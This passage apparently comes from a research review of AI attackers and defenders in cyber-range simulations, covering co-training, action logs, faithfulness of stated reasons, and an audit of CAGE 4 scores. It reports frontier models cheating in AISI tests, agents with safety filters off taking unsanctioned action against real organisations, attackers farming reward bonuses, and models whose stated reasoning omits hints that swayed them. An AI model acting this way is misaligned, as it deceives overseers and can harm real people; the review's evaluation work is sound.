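The attacker also repeated work in sessions longer than eight hours, because its record of the game grew too long for the model and the software's summaries lost passwords and scan results. Although instructed to be patient and stealthy, it scanned widely and tried large numbers of passwords. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept that this noise probably makes their defenders look better at detection than they are.

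The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, examined five models from OpenAI and Anthropic for cheating. All five used shortcuts or prohibited actions in cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious case from July 2026, when agents in a test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute's security team discovered it after noticing unusual data leaving its systems.

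A gym agent can exploit a flaw in its simulator, but none of its available actions reach the outside world. On real machines, researchers have to build that boundary themselves and review what the agents did before trusting a score.

### Training both sides together

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used models with fixed weights. Two students at Stanford instead trained an attacker and a defender together, so each practised against an opponent that was also learning. Their range has four deliberately vulnerable target machines. On each side, a small policy chooses a machine and a type of tool, and Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, writes the command. The students trained both the policy and the language model with PPO, whereas most hybrid agents in gyms keep the language model frozen.

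The attacker's reward depends on the furthest stage it has reached. Stealing passwords is worth 0.5 points, running commands on a target 1.5, reading a flag available to an ordinary user 3.5, and reading a flag that requires root access 8. When the attacker reaches a higher stage, it earns only the difference between the two stages' values, so repeating an earlier success gains nothing. The defender loses what the attacker earns and gains 0.4 to 0.5 points for each type of weakness it closes. If the defender takes a required service offline, the attacker gets a similar bonus, which discourages the kind of shutdown seen in MHBench.

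The students compared this with the same model playing both sides without training:

| Furthest stage reached or passed | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Stole passwords | 5% of episodes | 71% |
| Ran commands on a target | 5% | 21% |
| Captured a user's flag | 2% | 21% |
| Captured a root flag | 0% | 3% |

The attacker clearly got better at stealing passwords. The results for later stages are less certain, because the students trained each version once and the 3% represents a single root flag. One flag at 3% implies about 30 to 40 episodes in total, which is very little practice for a gym environment.

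There is much less evidence that the defender improved at defending. The share of its commands that ran correctly rose from 51% to 76%, and it learned to repair some settings and file permissions. Yet the attacker got further after both sides had trained than before. Because both had changed, this could mean a better attacker, a worse defender or both. Testing the trained attacker against the untrained defender, and the untrained attacker against the trained defender, would help separate these explanations.

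In earlier versions of the project, the students gave the attacker bonuses for intermediate progress, and it learned to repeat port scans or to stop once it had stolen passwords. It reached root only after they removed those bonuses. This fits the suggestion that Shaikh and colleagues' attackers got stuck collecting points for discovery on the 1,010-host network, but doesn't prove it. The average reward was also misleading. The trained attacker earned less than the untrained one because it replaced safe scans with risky exploits that usually failed.

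### Frontier attackers on better-secured ranges

Newer models are much stronger attackers than Claude Opus 4.6, but the best-known tests of them don't include a defender that responds. In 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated company networks. The model succeeded in six of ten attempts on one network and three of ten on the other, which no model had completed before. AISI describes both networks as undefended, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI said it couldn't be sure the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

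A harder test followed in December. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the Zero Energy range has stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run, but the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

The models had to gain administrator control of a research network, starting without a password for it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models ran their own experiments, built tools and devised new techniques. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

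Zero Energy's machines run automatic security software, but no person or AI model responds to intrusions. It therefore tests attackers against strong fixed defences, and is closer to a gym with a scripted defender than to the exercises with Claude on both sides. The long runs suggest an active defender could make a difference. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed its attacker after 32 minutes in one exercise and about two hours in the other. A defender that fast would have had more than 13 hours left to respond in a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run.

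The defender would first have to notice something, though, and the Astra models may be quieter than the noisy attacker in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*. In *AgentCyberRange*, an open set of ranges from June 2026, frontier systems touched decoys and left warning signs when defences were active. Their results were also unstable from run to run, and they often failed to follow up a break-in. Those tests came before both Astra models.

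The stronger attackers also make the earlier successful defences less reassuring. In the undefended company exercise, Claude Opus 4.6 relied entirely on factory-set or reused passwords and ordinary administration tools. A defender can stop that kind of attack by changing every password and closing unneeded connections, without understanding much about its opponent. Those measures might do far less against a model that can find a new route into a network when nobody has planted one. AISI could test this directly on the ranges it is planning, which will have active monitoring and real-time incident response.

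## What action logs and stated reasons show

Two defenders can earn similar scores by playing very differently, so some researchers have looked at their actions. Castro and colleagues could also study the reasons behind the actions, because their language models stated one each time they acted. They analysed one 500-step CAGE 4 game in which o3-mini guarded the headquarters zones alongside four KEEP agents, and excluded the first step, which left 499 reasons.

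### Four groups of reasons

Castro and colleagues used an embedding model, which turned each reason into a list of 3,072 numbers so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. They compressed each list to three numbers and sorted the results with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points into the same group. Two standard checks favoured four groups. GPT-4o summarised each group in a sentence, and the researchers wrote their own summaries too:

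| Reasons | Situation | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | No suspicious activity | Place decoys as a precaution, or analyse a host |
| 103 | Repeated low-level alerts about connections, or a warning from another agent | Analyse after alerts; Remove as a precaution after a warning |
| 101 | An earlier action still in progress | Analyse, to check that a decoy works and to catch red early |
| 93 | A failed decoy or analysis | Analyse, to find out whether a bad configuration or an intruder caused the failure |

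These groups closely match what the adapter's short text can contain: no alerts, an alert or message, an action in progress, or a failed action. The researchers see a structured defensive strategy in the groups, and each response is sensible enough, but a script with one rule for each case might produce much the same pattern. Of the 499 reasons, 194 (39%) were mainly about the agent's own unfinished or failed actions rather than the attacker.

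The stated reasons exposed mistakes that an action log wouldn't show, since a Remove based on a misread message is logged the same way as one based on a message read correctly. In some cases, o3-mini mistook a message from agent 3 for one from agent 4. In others, it changed the meaning of an action, even though the prompt by then defined every action. Castro and colleagues don't report how many of these errors occurred, so it's unclear how much damage they did.

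### Requested actions and executed actions

The researchers also compared o3-mini's actions with those of a KEEP agent in one game each against the standard attacker. KEEP mostly chose Monitor, Sleep and Remove. It tended to analyse a suspicious host before doing anything else to it, and it rarely used Restore or blocked traffic. o3-mini mostly placed decoys and analysed hosts. It used Remove or blocked traffic when other agents warned of a possible compromise, and it avoided Restore.

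Castro and colleagues describe KEEP as passive. Some of the contrast with the language model comes from their prompt, which didn't offer Monitor or Sleep, and KEEP may have had to wait some of the time. Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4 silently discards any action sent to an agent still busy with an earlier one. KEEP's code checks whether an agent is busy, so the agent has to wait after starting any action that takes more than one step, and that wait could appear in a log as Sleep. This would explain why KEEP so often followed nearly every other kind of action with Sleep.

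The discarded actions also make o3-mini's choices hard to count. It gave an action and a reason at every step, but a decoy or an analysis takes two steps. An agent that chose only these could complete at most 250 of them in a game, so up to half of its answers would have had no effect. Requests can also change without affecting play. When Rice and colleagues switched off the corresponding check in H-MARL Expert, it began requesting Restores while busy, but the actions that ran were identical at every step.

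### Reading agents that give no reasons

For a trained policy, researchers can compare the actions with the true state of the network, which the simulator records but the defender never sees. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for two CAGE 2 defenders, the competition winner from team Cardiffuni and the third-place entry from team Mindrake. Each played 9,000 games, and the researchers recorded the state of all 12 exposed hosts before every defensive action.

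About 56% of the winner's actions were Removes. Remove works only on hosts where red has user-level access, and Removes on such hosts made up 0.26% of the winner's actions, so fewer than one Remove in 200 could have had any effect. CAGE 2 does not penalize Remove, so the reward did not discourage its overuse, and the policy seems to have used it when little was happening. Mindrake's defender placed decoys at those times, which was more useful. On hosts with decoys, up to 94% of the exploits that would have given red immediate full control failed.

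The two defenders cleared most intruders with Restore, usually within a step or two of the break-in. Both overused it. Between 65% and 70% of their Restores were on hosts where red had only user-level access, and Remove would have worked without the penalty.

From the action counts alone, the winner would look like a defender that constantly fought off intruders. The two defenders would also look very different, although their scores were close and red's intrusions followed similar patterns against both. KEEP's frequent Removes in CAGE 4 could be the same kind of filler. Castro and colleagues' counts don't show whether they were, because they don't include the state of the host when each Remove was used.

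Whether an action was a good one can depend on the evidence the defender had as well as the true state of the host. Rice and colleagues judged the accuracy of the same Restores by each standard and got different figures. A Restore on a clean host may be a reasonable response to a convincing false alert.

#### Watching an attacker learn

Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, studied attackers in CyberBattleSim during training. Their explanations have two layers. The strategic layer compares ways of exploring the network and splits each attack into an early and a late phase, divided at the point where the attacker has captured half the machines. The tactical layer tracks which actions the attacker comes to prefer.

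For a deep Q-learning agent, the tactical layer uses the agent's reward estimates, called Q-values, and tracks which past experiences the agent replays most often. These are the experiences whose outcomes differed most from the agent's estimates. For a PPO agent, the layer uses the scores from which the policy computes its action probabilities.

Goel and colleagues measured the entropy of a PPO agent's policy during training on a network of 500 machines. Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions and near zero when it almost always picks the same one. It collapsed between episodes 19 and 25, while the reward was still improving. The reward then fell and didn't recover. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent's preferred action was always to try to connect to a Git service, which stores source code. A developer monitoring entropy could have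 stopped the run before the reward fell.

Goel and colleagues say that the collapse inside the policy caused the fall in reward. The order of events is consistent with this explanation, but they didn't test it, for example by keeping entropy high in a second run and checking whether the reward still fell.

Their paper also interprets the same behaviour in opposite ways. In one passage, the researchers take PPO's preference for the Git connection as evidence that it had learned an important way of moving through the network. In a later passage, they describe the same preference in the same network as repetitive behaviour on which the agent got stuck. The numbers show only what the agent preferred, so both explanations are the researchers' interpretations.

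### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

The reason a language model gives for an action is part of its output, so it needs explaining as much as the action does. A model writes its reply in order, so a reason that comes after the action can't have influenced the action. Models like o3-mini also produce hidden reasoning before they reply, but the 499 reasons came from the replies.

A model's stated reason may be true and sensible but not have influenced its choice. Tholl and colleagues' teacher model favoured whichever hosts came first in the prompt. A defender with this bias could analyse the first host on its list and explain that the host had a suspicious connection. The connection might be real, but the defender would have picked a different host if the list had been in another order.

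Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, measured how often models' stated reasoning acknowledges an influence of this kind. He gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases, a written hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models.

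By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, which Shaikh and colleagues used as an attack planner, the figures were 93% and zero. The reasons in Castro and colleagues' study are closer to answers than to reasoning, so they may also leave out information that influenced the models.

The rates depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study but 39% in an earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that a model may mention a hint that didn't affect its reasoning, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Young's multiple-choice questions also differ greatly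 from network defence. The results are a good reason to doubt that stated reasons are complete, but they don't give an error rate for cyber agents.

### Scrambling the plan

A stronger test is to change the reason or plan, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes. Shaikh and colleagues did this with their trained attacker in CAGE 4. When they scrambled the planner's goals, the executor's action counts stayed exactly the same, so the plan was not guiding its actions.

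The executor's reward may explain this. It depended only on what the defender lost in the executor's own zone, with no bonus for following the planner's goal. An executor that learned to attack well from the network state alone could ignore the planner without losing reward.

This perfect match is a little surprising, because even a weak influence would usually change a few actions over many long games. A programming error that kept the goal from reaching the executor would produce the same result. Shaikh and colleagues describe the test in only a few sentences and don't mention checking for such an error. They could rule it out by confirming that changing the goal changes the executor's action probabilities at least slightly.

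They ran the test only on the reinforcement-learning attacker, and only in CAGE 4, so it is not evidence that the plans of their language-model attackers also had no effect. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that the usual planner-and-executor design doesn't force the executor to follow the plan, and that success at the task doesn't show that the executor followed it.

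#### The same test for a language model

A test of a language-model planner could start from saved moments in earlier games. At each moment, the executor would choose an action twice with the planner's real goal and once with a goal that the same planner wrote in a different game. Language models often vary their answers, so the two choices with the real goal measure how much the action changes by chance:

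effect of the plan = share of actions that change with a swapped goal − share that change on a simple repeat

If swapping the goal changed 40% of actions and repeating the test with the original goal changed 15%, the plan would account for about 25 of the 40 percentage points. Full games with swapped goals would then show whether the plan also affects success.

Using the planner's own goals matters because text that doesn't fit may have little effect on a model. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that hand-written changes to a model's reasoning had almost no effect on its behaviour, while replacements the model generated in the same context had a much larger effect. The test also needs harmless changes for comparison, such as rewording the goal. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), adding a neutral sentence that named no action changed the preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

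If the executor's actions stayed the same without the plan, it might have been ignoring the plan, or it might have arrived at the same one by itself. Software agents in *From Plan to Action* (2026) went through the phases of a standard plan even without being told to follow it. Giving the executor a goal it would be unlikely to choose, such as leaving a promising zone for another one, would distinguish between these explanations.

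Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a similar test outside cybersecurity. Their agents had to archive log files without moving any that were locked. They created pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it kept its original reasoning, but it moved the file in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning from the unlocked version, even though the history in its prompt showed that the file was locked.

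In that experiment, the reasoning clearly influenced the action. But when the researchers changed only the statements about the lock in the reasoning, the model's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. The model seems to have followed the reasoning's conclusion more than the fact that was supposed to justify it. Results also varied between models, so each planner and executor would need its own test. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, followed swapped reasoning in the simple version of the task but hardly did so when a lock had changed partway through.

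The hybrid attacker in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* would need a more careful version of the scrambling test. Its language model chooses the target host, so scrambling the whole plan would certainly change the attack. Keeping the target and scrambling only the suggested kind of action, the tactic and the risk level would show whether the trained controller uses the rest of the plan. The controller is more likely to use it than the October executor is, because the controller's training rewarded following the plan.

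For the all-language-model attackers, the most informative swap would be to replace the planner's plan with a better one. Researchers could take gpt-oss, which rarely used its root access in CAGE 4, and give its executor a hand-written goal to carry out an impact on a suitable server it already controlled. If impacts became common, the planner had been setting the wrong goals; otherwise, the executor was failing to carry out good ones.

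## How much a difference in score means

Many comparisons between language models and trained policies rest on CAGE 4 scores. Rice and colleagues published an audit of those scores in November 2026. They had set out to measure how much a supervisor could add to a trained defender, but found they first had to work out what the score measured.

They first ran the released versions of KEEP and H-MARL Expert in a fixed software setup and recorded every action the simulator carried out. KEEP averaged −191.34, close to its leaderboard score of −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, close to its published −129.53. The problems are in how people interpret these scores.

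### Actions that disappear

The simulator discards any action sent to a busy agent without giving an error message, and the log shows only a Sleep. Under the official rules, agents must wait for an action to finish, and the developers describe the discarding as intended. But the list of numbers specified in the rules as a blue agent's observation doesn't include whether the agent is busy, so an agent that relies on this list has to track its own actions to know when it is busy.

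CybORG also deducts its one-point charge for every Restore it receives, including those it discards. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid wasted charges because their code reads the busy state from elsewhere in the simulator. Rice and colleagues switched this check off and ran the same 100 episodes again:

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
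| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Extra Restores requested per episode | 103.45 | 145.98 |

Each Restore deducts one point, so the extra requests account for the entire loss. KEEP scored 3.87 points better on everything else, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Both defenders protected the network about as well as before but lost more points to Restore requests.

The Restore charge also matters when the check is on, making up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's. KEEP requests about 77 Restores per episode and H-MARL Expert about 37, so Restore charges account for about 40 of the 51 points between them. Removing the charge wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap by that much, because a defender trained without it might use Restore differently.

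Discarded actions do more harm when the sender proceeds as if they had worked. Rice and colleagues wrote a supervisor rule that has access to the true state of the network, orders an agent to Restore a compromised host, and then gives that agent no further orders for at least 32 steps. When the rule did not check whether agents were busy, 60.5% of its orders took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL Expert. When it waited for an idle agent, about 99% took effect.

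Against the researchers' hand-written attacker, waiting improved the score by 172.7 points with KEEP and 316.3 with H-MARL Expert. The charge accounts for only 11.8 and 20.9 of those points, respectively. Most of the difference came from Restores that never happened and the long silence after each one.

Some of the researchers' early conclusions depended on the version that didn't wait for idle agents. Decoys had seemed harmful because a rule-based defender with decoys scored 243.6 points below a similar defender without them. Once the supervisor and the defenders waited, the difference shrank to 40.7 points.

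### What a language model would lose

Rice and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate, although they didn't test a language model. A defender that couldn't see the busy state would lose a point for each Restore it sent to a busy agent. A model that never used Restore would lose nothing this way. If all five agents requested a Restore at every step, they would send 2,500 in an episode, but each takes five steps, so the simulator would run only 500 and the defender would lose 2,000 points for the rest.

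The models that Castro and colleagues tested could see when an action was in progress but had no way to wait. Since o3-mini avoided Restore, it probably lost few points to penalties for Restores that never ran. Castro and colleagues published no action counts for GPT-4o-mini, which played the all-model games, so it is unclear how much of its loss came from these penalties.

Giving the model a memory could make this problem worse. In the CAGE 2 tests by Bogdanov and colleagues, the note-keeping program marks a host as clean after a Restore. This is safe in CAGE 2 because every action finishes in one step. In CAGE 4, the same program could mark a host as clean after a discarded Restore, and the model would then fail to respond to an intruder, much as the supervisor did for 32 steps.

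Red's requests can also be discarded, although red isn't penalized for this. An exploit takes four steps, so an attacker that makes a request at every step wastes three requests per exploit. The standard scripted attacker waits for each action to finish. Shaikh and colleagues call their executor at every step and don't say whether it waits when busy. Their success rates are based on what happened on the network, so discarded requests can't inflate them, but their language models may have used some tokens on actions that could never run.

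### How much is chance

The official evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate each network, but not those a policy uses to choose its actions. KEEP samples each action from a probability distribution, so the same command can produce different scores. A two-episode test gave −196.5 on the first run and −181 on the second.

To measure this variation, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 networks against the standard attacker. Scores on the same network varied with a standard deviation of 59.39 points, while the differences between networks had a standard deviation of only 21.03. About 89% of the variance therefore came from KEEP's own random choices and the way the game unfolded after them. Combining the two gives the spread of a single episode, and dividing by the square root of the number of episodes gives the standard error of an average:

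standard deviation of one episode = √(59.39² + 21.03²) ≈ 63

standard error over 100 episodes = 63 / √100 = 6.3

standard error over 2 episodes = 63 / √2 ≈ 45

With an error of 6.3 points, KEEP's score can still be distinguished from H-MARL Expert's. The top two teams on the CAGE 4 leaderboard are 4.65 points apart, which is too close to distinguish them if their scores vary as much as KEEP's.

Castro and colleagues ran two episodes per condition, so an average for KEEP would typically be off by about 45 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of √(45² + 45²), or about 63 points. The GPT-4o-mini team scored about 2,050 points below the KEEP team, roughly 33 times that standard error.

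GPT-4o-mini's scores may vary much more than KEEP's, because a badly defended network can lose more points. In the audit, the scores of a team that did nothing had a standard deviation of 1,340 points between episodes. Even if GPT-4o-mini's scores varied that much, each published average covers ten episodes, two against each of five attackers, so the standard error of the gap would be about 424 points. The gap is nearly five times that. Chance doesn't explain it, but the missing memory, the hidden reward and the lack of a waiting action might explain part of it.

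Chance could easily explain the smaller differences, however. In the prompt trials, giving GPT-3.5 Turbo the role of a security expert improved its average by 42.5 points, less than the 63 points of noise expected even from a team as steady as KEEP. The teams in those trials scored between −2,888 and −4,620, far below KEEP but above the −6,593 for doing nothing, so their spread was probably also between 63 and 1,340 points. If it was near the top of that range, even the 922 points that GPT-4o-mini lost with the chosen prompt could be due to chance.

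The same doubt applies to the finding that GPT-4o-mini did worse than no defence against the attacker that prioritizes impact, because both scores are averages of two games.

These error estimates are rough, because KEEP's scores vary much more between runs on some networks than on others. The standard deviation was 36.5 points on the median network but 335.4 on one. A two-episode test that included that network could be off by far more than 45 points. Scores also vary more against stronger attackers. The standard error over 100 episodes rises from 6.3 to 32.4 against the hand-written attacker.

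Scores also depend on how the policy picks its actions. When Rice and colleagues made KEEP always take its most probable action instead of sampling, its score fell from −187 to −552. Doppalapudi and colleagues also had their PPO executor always take its most probable action in Cyberwheel. Their trained defender may therefore have scored lower than it would have with sampling, although nobody has shown that the effect is as large in Cyberwheel.

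#### Training the same defender again

Repeating an evaluation doesn't show how much scores depend on luck in training. KEEP's public training code starts every episode from the same network layout, leaves some of the randomness uncontrolled, and generates 25 episodes for each policy update but learns from only five. Rice and colleagues corrected the first two problems, kept the five-episode updates, and trained three copies for 2,000 updates. The copies scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97, and only one matched the released version. Two were still improving when training stopped, so some copies may have needed more training.

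The length of training can even reverse a result. The researchers also trained four pairs of KEEP agents, with the busy check in one agent of each pair and not in the other. After 100 updates, the agents without the check were ahead in every pair, by an average of 1,213 points. After 200 updates, they were behind in every pair and stayed behind until the comparison ended at 400.

In the audit, the copies trained with the check averaged −458 after 400 updates, a fifth of the full training. The KEEP team that Castro and colleagues trained scored lower, averaging −493. It may have had too little training, but it also faced different attackers.

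### What counts as a correct recovery

Some studies report precision alongside the score. This is the share of a defender's recovery actions that were correct, and it depends on what "correct" means. Rice and colleagues judged KEEP's Restores by two standards:

| Standard | Correct Restores |
|---|---|
| Red was on the host just before the Restore finished | 45.6% |
| An alert had named the host since its last Restore or Remove | 71.6% |

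Choosing among blue's hosts at random would be right 18.9% of the time by the first standard, so KEEP does much better than guessing. The alert standard is easy to meet because green users set off false alerts, and an alert counts until a recovery action clears it. In a related test, hosts with an outstanding alert had an intruder only 28.5% of the time.

The ACDZero paper reports a precision of 71% for ACDZero, a CAGE 4 defender that searches ahead through possible moves, and 61% for KEEP. According to Rice and colleagues, the paper doesn't define what counts as correct. Changing the definition moves KEEP's figure by 26 percentage points, so a ten-point lead means little unless the definition is known.

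Higher precision doesn't guarantee a better score, either. In another test, the supervisor rule ordered a Restore whenever it detected a compromised host, without pausing between orders. Precision rose to 65.2%, but the score was 333 points below KEEP's. Blue was penalized for all of the roughly 402 orders sent per episode, though only about 74 took effect. When the rule waited until agents were idle, exactly the same actions ran and the score was within six points of KEEP's.

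Rice and colleagues made this kind of mistake themselves. At first, they checked each host after the Restore had finished. Red was already gone by then, so nearly every successful Restore counted as wrong.

### Similar problems in other studies

The audit covers only CAGE 4 and two trained defenders. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and found at least two of 11 common pitfalls in every paper, with an average of 5.8. About 71% of the papers didn't fully show that training had settled on a stable policy, and 67% didn't properly examine how much results vary between training runs. The review leaves out teams of agents, so these figures don't describe the CAGE 4 studies. Some of its experiments are still relevant because they use MiniCAGE, a version of the single-defender CAGE 2 game.

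One experiment switched between CAGE 2's direct and sweeping attackers from training to testing. These are the defenders' average scores:

| Trained against | Tested on direct | Tested on sweeping | Tested on a mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacker | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Sweeping attacker | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

A defender trained against the direct attacker lost more than five times as many points to the sweeping one. McFadden and colleagues recommend training against both. A defender trained against only one attacker did better against that attacker than a defender trained against both, but worse against the other. Against a mix of the two attackers, the defender trained against both scored only 1.2 points higher than the one trained against the direct attacker, a difference well within the margin of error.

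Even the order of play affected the score. A defender that had always moved first in training scored −17.2 when it moved first in the test and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. A defender trained to move second scored only slightly worse when it moved first. A test that keeps the familiar attacker and turn order therefore favours the trained policy over a language model that has encountered neither.

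A trained baseline can also look weaker than it is. McFadden and colleagues trained PPO in MiniCAGE with four groups of settings, 20 times per group. Changing a single setting, such as the learning rate, had a large effect on the results. Partway through training, an agent near the top of one group's range would have looked like the second best of the four, although that group's average was lower. Many comparisons with language models use one PPO agent with one group of settings, so a language model can win because the researchers tuned PPO badly or had an unlucky run.

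The review also discusses how much of a result comes from the learned policy and how much from the actions the researchers made available. In a test where agents altered records of malware behaviour to get past a detector, random alterations achieved much of the trained agents' success. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) includes no such random baseline for its hybrid attacker.

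*Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models in security and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. The pitfalls include unclear model versions, test material that was already in the training data, and inputs cut short to fit the model. Castro and colleagues, for example, name models such as GPT-4o-mini without giving a dated version.

### Which comparisons are fair

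The main studies differ in nearly every condition that could affect the result:

| Study | Players | Episodes | Memory | Knowledge of the reward | Trained in the same simulator | Opponent | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigaki and colleagues | GPT-4; Q-learning | 30 for GPT-4 | Recent actions | Q-learning learned from it | Q-learning | None, or a fixed detection rule | Games won |
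| Castro and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini; KEEP | 2 per attacker | Last action | KEEP learned from it; withheld from GPT-4o-mini | KEEP | Five scripted attackers | CAGE 4 score |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Six language models; CAGE 2 winner | 25 for the best design | Depends on the design | Models told only that Restore is costly | CAGE 2 winner | One scripted attacker | CAGE 2 score |
| Doppalapudi and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B; PPO | 20 | Past alerts | PPO learned from it | PPO | One scripted attacker | Attacker's success rates |
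| Shaikh and colleagues | Three language-model attackers; three PPO attackers | 200 | Summary of the network state | PPO learned from it | PPO | H-MARL Expert; trained Cyberwheel defenders | Episodes with disruption |
| Shaikh, Bastian and Shah | 14 language models; PPO; hybrids | 200 | Notes on earlier episodes in some hybrids | PPO learned from a reward designed for the hybrid | PPO, alone and in hybrids | H-MARL Expert | Episodes with a compromise |
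| Masukawa and colleagues | Trained and untrained planners; PPO | Three runs of 500 in CAGE 4 | Summary of an earlier game | Trained planner and PPO learned from rewards | Trained planner and PPO | Five trained defenders | Defender's score |
| Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6; alias2-mini | One session per defender in each professional exercise | Record of the session | No reward | Neither | Claude Opus 4.6 as attacker | Flags or hosts captured |

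Whether a comparison is fair depends on the question it is meant to answer. Someone who wants a defender for CAGE 4 today can reasonably compare a trained KEEP with an unprepared GPT-4o-mini, and the result is clear. The same games can't show which agent responds better to an intruder, because the two played under very different conditions.

Bogdanov and colleagues fairly tested what a language model gains from better notes, because they changed only the design. Their comparison with the CAGE 2 winner is less fair, because the winner had trained for that game and they took its score from the published competition results.

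The 200-episode tests by Shaikh and colleagues are suitable for comparing how much damage their attackers would do to a particular defender, because the measure is the same for all of them and neither kind of attacker trained on it directly. The tests are less suitable for finding the cause of a difference, because too much changed between settings. Doppalapudi and colleagues ran one of the more even contests, although their measure did not count the harm of isolating clean hosts.

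The attackers compared with the hybrid were probably at a disadvantage, so that comparison can't show whether an attacker needs both parts. Masukawa and colleagues compared the same planner with and without training, which is a good way to measure what training adds but not to compare language models with reinforcement learning. The sessions run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues can show what a language-model defender did in a particular network, but not how often it would succeed.

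### What the audit asks researchers to publish

Rice and colleagues examined five published sets of CAGE 4 results, including the official leaderboard. None gave enough information to establish that its scores were comparable. One set compared a defender called HC-MARL, which scored −131.6 and −146.2, with H-MARL at −181.62. That H-MARL score is for the weaker Meta version. H-MARL Expert scored −129.53, which is better than both HC-MARL scores. HC-MARL also used seven agents in a game designed for five.

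The audit recommends five disclosures for every published score:

1. **The exact agent.** Researchers should identify the saved policy and the version of the code, and say whether they used the released policy or trained a new one.
2. **Sampling and spread.** They should give the number of episodes, the random seeds for the network and the policy, and the way the policy picks its actions. They should also say whether a "±" describes variation between episodes, evaluations or training runs.
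3. **The measure and the scenario.** They should define what they scored and on which version of the game. A precision figure needs a definition of a correct action.
4. **The attacker.** A ranking against one attacker may not hold against another.
5. **How they counted actions.** They should say whether a count covers requested or completed actions, how many Restores the agents requested and completed, and whether every agent's actions went through the part of the simulator that charges for them.

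Identifying a language-model agent exactly would require its dated model version, full prompt and adapter code, because changing the adapter alone can greatly change the score.
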